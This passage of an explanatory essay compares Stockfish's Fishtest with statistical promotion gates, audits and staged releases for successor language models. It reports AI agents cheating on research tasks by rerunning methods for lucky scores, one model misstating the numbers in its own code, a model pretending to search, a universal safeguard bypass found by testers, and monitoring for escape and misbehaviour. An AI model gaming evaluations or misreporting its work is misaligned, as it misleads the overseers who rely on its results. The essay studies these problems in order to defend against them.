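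Chen and colleagues used Claude models to build, review code and judge the simulated conversations. In their main experiments, the models under test came from other families and the rules forbade training them on Claude's outputs, so self-preference could have had little effect. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. A general preference for Claude would raise both figures and mostly cancel out. But the 65% result was the best of more than 50 attempts, so the true difference is probably larger than 7 points.

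For this experiment, Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated. That is a sensible condition for a promotion gate, but it works only if this awareness can be detected.

### Reruns and human audits

A second party can remove the luck from a winning result by training the model again with new random seeds. The evidence for this safeguard is strong because rerunning a method to get a lucky score is a common form of cheating. Chen and colleagues' monitor, another Claude model, flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and 26 of those were reruns of the same method in the hope of a better score. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was one of these reruns. Five fresh runs of a winner chosen from 150 methods would add only about 3% to the compute used for training.

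Reruns won't reveal an error in the test itself if the second party uses the same test code, just as Fishtest can't find a fault that all its workers share by comparing them. Reruns also wouldn't have corrected Sol's 35%, which depended on how Epoch accounted for training time. To correct it, somebody had to notice that the method was slow and decide what a fair comparison was.

Human reviewers are better able to catch such problems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, using thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World, and one reviewer wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of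 post hoc choices". This evidence is limited because the test covered only two papers and the reviewers knew the questions unusually well.

Auditors need the code and experiment records as well as the report. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated paper reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation", and that review with access to the underlying work reveals three kinds of failure. In peralice's tests, the grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. peralice at first thought the grader was wrong because the model's explanations were convincing, but the model had misstated the numbers in its own code.

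People can't check everything in this way. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. At those rates, an hour of human auditing costs as much as about 37 hours of an agent's work. AISI warns that faster development could outpace developers' ability to measure capabilities and assess risks.

Checking a random sample takes less work. If 2.4% of attempts involve cheating, as in Chen and colleagues' project, an auditor who examines 50 has about a 70% chance of finding at least one case, and one who examines 125 has about a 95% chance. A sample can show whether cheating is happening in the project, but it would usually miss the winning attempt, so the auditor should also examine every promoted candidate. The 2.4% also includes only the cheating that the monitor detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of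 it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but notes that this might not be true of future models.

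## A promotion test for a successor language model

Most parts of Fishtest's procedure have a counterpart in a test that compares a new language model with the one in use.

| Stockfish | Language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two games from one opening, sides swapped | Both models attempt the same task | The models don't play each other, so the tasks can become too easy |
| Opening book | Task set | Users' requests vary more than chess positions, and they change over time |
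| Elo bounds | The gain worth detecting and the largest tolerated loss | Each ability needs its own limit on losses |
| Short games, then long ones | Short questions, then long agent tasks | The two stages measure partly different abilities |
| Match against an old release | Match against a fixed old model on fresh tasks | Somebody has to collect the fresh tasks |

Unlike an opponent in self-play, the tasks don't get harder as the models improve. Once the incumbent passes 98% of them, a successor can gain at most two percentage points, however much better it is.

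Building the task set from requests that the incumbent handled badly favours the candidate, because any model with different weaknesses will look better on them. Such requests are also a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. OpenAI has a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, predictions based on these prompts were right 54% of the time about whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Predictions based on replaying ordinary conversations were right 92% of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour, counting only those whose frequency changed by at least half. Ordinary conversations also look less like tests. An automated detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

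### How many tasks

Let d be the share of tasks on which the models disagree and m the true gain, both as fractions. For a 5% limit on false promotion and an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the number of tasks is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d/m² = 6.18 × d/m².

The candidate passes if it leads by at least 1.645 standard errors. It has an 80% chance of passing if its true gain is 0.842 standard errors above that threshold.

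If the models disagree on 10% of tasks and the candidate's gain is one percentage point, the test needs about 6,200 tasks. The candidate wins about 340 of the roughly 620 tasks on which they disagree and loses about 280. Detecting a gain of half a point takes four times as many tasks.

| Tasks on which the models disagree | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 1 point | Gain of ½ point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 3,100 | 12,400 |
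| 10% | 1,500 | 6,200 | 24,700 |
| 25% | 3,900 | 15,500 | 61,800 |

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured disagreement between original models and compressed versions, which are cheaper to run, in 1,707 comparisons. Median disagreement was 12%, and the middle half of the comparisons ranged from 6% to 23%. A newly trained successor will probably disagree with its predecessor more often than a compressed copy does. Harder tests don't necessarily need more tasks, because disagreement isn't always higher on them. The median was 14% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but 5% on GPQA, which has harder science questions.

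Singh uses the same formula to plan tests of whether two models are equivalent. Two equally good models then have only about a 60% chance of passing, instead of the stated 80%, because they have to pass a test in each direction. The formula is correct for a promotion gate, which only has to rule out a loss.

Some gaps are too small to be worth measuring. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a comparison in which two models disagreed on 241 questions and one won just one more of them than the other. If that were the true gap, confirming it would take about 2.4 million questions. A developer facing such a small gap should use a non-inferiority test instead.

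Developers also need to choose the scoring program before the test and keep it unchanged. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting a final answer from a model's text, the measured accuracy of the same outputs on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23% to 57%.

### Ten categories

Dividing the tasks into categories leaves few tasks for each check. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 questions per language. If two systems disagree on a quarter of them, a test with a 1% limit can reliably detect only a gap of at least 34 points, so the benchmark doesn't rank systems by language. Larger categories can have the same problem. With 108 questions and the same rate of disagreement, a lead has to reach 9.4 points to be significant at the 5% level, according to *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026). A true lead of that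 size would reach significance only about half the time.

A workable gate might have ten categories of 1,500 tasks each and allow a loss of up to 3 points in any category. If the two models' results differ on 10% of tasks, a category passes when the candidate's losses exceed its wins by no more than 24 tasks. The candidate must also show a statistically significant gain across all 15,000 tasks, which requires a measured improvement of about 0.4 points.

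| True change in the candidate, points | Chance of passing the overall test | Chance of passing all ten category checks |
|---|---|---|
| +1 in every category | 99% | 99% |
| 0 in every category | 5% | 81% |
| +1.5 in nine, −2 in the tenth | over 99% | 34% |
| +2 in nine, −8 in the tenth | 99% | under 0.01% |

The category checks prevent the last promotion, which the overall test would almost always allow. They don't need a stricter limit for multiple testing, because the candidate has to pass all of them. If the candidate has lost 3 points in one category, the check on that category alone limits its chance of promotion to 5%.

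Requiring ten passes causes more false rejections. If each check passed an unchanged category 80% of the time, all ten would pass only 11% of the time. With 1,500 tasks, each check passes an unchanged category 98% of the time. Achieving the same reliability with a 2-point limit would require about 33,000 tasks in all, and with a 1-point limit about 134,000. Developers will probably want the tighter limits only for a few categories, such as refusing dangerous requests. They should measure losses from a fixed anchor so that small losses can't add up over successive promotions.

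### Related tasks

These figures assume independent tasks, but test sets often contain several questions about one document or several bugs from one program. A model that misreads the document may get all of its questions wrong. If tasks come in groups of g, and ρ is the correlation between the candidate's leads on two tasks in the same group, n tasks are worth only

n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the gate's 15,000 tasks are worth about 7,900. If the testers allow for this, the chance that an unchanged candidate passes all ten category checks falls from 81% to 19%. If they ignore it, a 3-point loss in a category has about a 12% chance of passing instead of 5%.

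Testers can treat each group as one result and calculate the standard error from the differences between groups, as Fishtest does with pairs of games. This reduces the standard error in chess but will usually increase it here. Testers can then reduce it by collecting more documents or programs instead of more questions about each.

### Cheap tests first

A promotion test for language models can copy Stockfish's two stages. It could begin with 1,000 short questions and reject a candidate that scores more than one percentage point below the incumbent. If exactly one of the two models is correct on 10% of the questions, this rule would reject about 2% of candidates with a true gain of one point and about 98% of those with a true loss of three. As in Stockfish, the first test should be lenient, since some improvements appear only on long tasks.

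Simulations can serve the same purpose. The digital bank Nubank tests new versions of its customer-service agents on simulated customers before real customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes and revealed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But tools that would change a customer's account returned made-up responses, so the simulation couldn't test their real effects. Nubank bases its deployment decisions on live evaluation.

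Sequential stopping saves little on short questions. At one cent per attempt, running both models on 15,000 questions costs $300. Long agent tasks are different. Take a test that tolerates a loss of up to 5 points, with 20% disagreement and $100 per attempt. A fixed-length test with a 5% limit and an 80% chance of passing an unchanged candidate needs 495 tasks, or $99,000 for both models. Wald's test with the same error rates would need roughly these numbers:

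| Candidate's true change | Average number of tasks | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points better | 150 | $30,000 |
| No change | 330 | $66,000 |
| 2.5 points worse | 380 | $76,000 |
| 5 points worse | 240 | $48,000 |

If testers run all the tasks at once and update the total as each one finishes, the quick tasks count first, and a candidate that does well on those may pass before the difficult ones are complete. Testers can avoid this by dividing the tasks into random batches and adding a batch's results to the total only when every task in it has finished. Smaller batches save more money but make the test take longer.

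### Few candidates, each expensive

Stockfish's developers can test thousands of changes for a single release, but a company may have only a handful of candidates for its next language model. Each candidate comes from a costly training run and many smaller experiments, so it is much more likely to be a real improvement than a typical Stockfish change. Consider a gate that promotes at most 5% of candidates that aren't improvements and 80% of those that are. If seven in ten candidates are improvements, fewer than 3% of promotions will be mistakes. If only one in ten is, as in the earlier example of Stockfish's submissions, up to 36% will be.

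Wrongly rejecting a better successor is therefore the worse mistake on ordinary measures of ability. A test needs about 6,200 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, and about 10,800 for a 95% chance. The extra tasks cost little compared with a training run.

A rejected language model is also easier to fix than a rejected chess patch, because developers can train it further or improve it on the category of tasks it failed. For targeted improvement they need to know which category that was, but gates like REUSE stay valid by reporting only whether the model passed. A sensible compromise is to diagnose failures on a separate set of tasks, then test the repaired model on tasks that nobody has used for diagnosis or testing.

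### Answers without a clear winner

The rules of chess decide who won, but to compare two letters or two pieces of advice, the gate has to rely on people or an automated judge, who may disagree or find the two answers equally good. These comparisons are also noisy. If the judge names a winner 60% of the time and calls the rest ties, the formula requires about 37,000 comparisons to detect a net lead of one percentage point and 1,500 to detect a lead of five.

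More comparisons wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update, because users liked it. It is safer to let preference votes block a promotion but not justify one. A candidate would have to improve on tasks with checkable answers and, in the votes, only avoid being liked much less than the current model. This would delay some models whose main improvement is better writing. For those, developers could have experts compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and check separately for flattery.

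### Rare failures

An average can't protect users from a failure that is severe but very rare. If a model fails at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A test with no failures therefore rules out only rates above about

3/n.

The table applies this to a model that has 100 million conversations a day after its release.

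| Test with no failures | Conversations or tasks | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate above | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Replayed conversations | 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 300 |
| 1% of users for three days | 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 10% of users for a week | 70 million | 1 in 23 million | 4 |

OpenAI's simulation paper acknowledges that simulations can miss rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Comparing the rates of rare failures between models also takes a lot of data. If the incumbent fails once in 100,000 conversations and the candidate twice, detecting the difference at the usual error rates takes about 1.9 million conversations with each model.

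The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. OpenAI's simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search while using its browser as a calculator 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations. The real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of the predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rates, and OpenAI traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. A developer who wants a safe limit should therefore allow for such differences as well as for chance.

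The bound does not apply when people search for failures on purpose. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that expert testers at AISI found a universal way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. An attacker who knows such a method can use it every time. Finding these weaknesses takes a deliberate search of each candidate, like training a new adversary against each version of KataGo.

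OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't verify the final configuration before the release. As with Stockfish's mix-up of May 2026, the remedy is to check that the released version is the one that passed. For a language model, the check should cover the model, its standing instructions and its safety filters, since a change to any of them can make earlier results irrelevant.

### Releasing in stages

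Developers can collect more evidence by giving the candidate to a few users first. Netflix does this with new versions of its software. Michael Scott Lindon of Netflix describes a *canary test*, in which a small random group of devices gets the new version and a control group keeps the old one. Netflix compares the groups continuously and cancels the release if the new version performs worse. Its statistical tests stay valid however often it checks the results.

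A canary test may track hundreds of measurements, such as loading time and video interruptions, that often rise and fall together. Lindon recommends a method based on e-values that limits the share of alarms that are false, however the measurements are related. With 200 measurements and a 5% limit, a single alarm needs an e-value of at least 4,000. If ten measurements show a problem at once, each needs only 400. For a language model, a developer may prefer a looser limit on false alarms when testing for serious harms, because a false alarm only delays the release.

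The promotion gate rejects the candidate unless there is evidence that it is good enough, whereas a canary test keeps it unless there is evidence of harm. If a canary test with few users finds no harm, that is weak evidence that the candidate is safe, so the test can't replace the gate. It also detects a failure only after the failure has reached a user, which is acceptable if the failure is a slow answer but not if it is help with a biological weapon.

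A successor model can be released to employees first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The episode is good evidence for releasing models in stages. The replay is weaker evidence that the fixes worked, because OpenAI had used the same incidents to design them.

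### OpenAI's stages and unpublished thresholds

OpenAI set out its current stages on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), which describes them as follows:

| Stage | Use | Main safeguards | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation, monitoring | Constant attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break out |
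| Internal deployment | Employees' ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can spot misbehaviour, partly on replayed coding sessions |
| External deployment | The public | Alignment, classifiers, later investigation | More safety tests, automated attacks, a review of alerts from internal use, and outside testing of the most capable models |

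These reviews are meant to determine whether the risk is acceptable, which can't be determined by comparing the model with the incumbent. A company can release a model that is worse than its predecessor in some respect if other safeguards cover the weakness. And unlike a stronger chess program, a stronger language model may need stricter safeguards. In September 2026 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, because with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that this rating requires stronger safeguards.

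For failures too rare to count, OpenAI wants to use *safety cases*, structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable, which can draw on isolation and monitoring as well as test scores. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as a goal. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. As with the ten category checks, one objection is enough to stop the run, but the vetoes give less protection than independent checks would because all the reviewers start from the same documents.

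OpenAI doesn't appear to publish the numbers outsiders would need to check a promotion decision: the smallest worthwhile gain, the largest tolerated loss in each category, the error limits and the number of candidates it tried. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that the risks of highly capable models be "sufficiently minimized" before deployment. An internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes estimating the probability and severity of several kinds of harm, but its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage.

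Thresholds are often missing even where they would be easy to state. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, taken from research papers, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation. None came with a margin stated in advance or with published task-by-task results.

A company has reasons to keep some thresholds private. A published limit on dangerous abilities might help attackers, and no single number captures a severe risk. But if nobody outside the company knows the limits before testing, the company can relax them after seeing the results. It could instead give them to independent assessors in advance. OpenAI already has a channel for this. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside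 the company.
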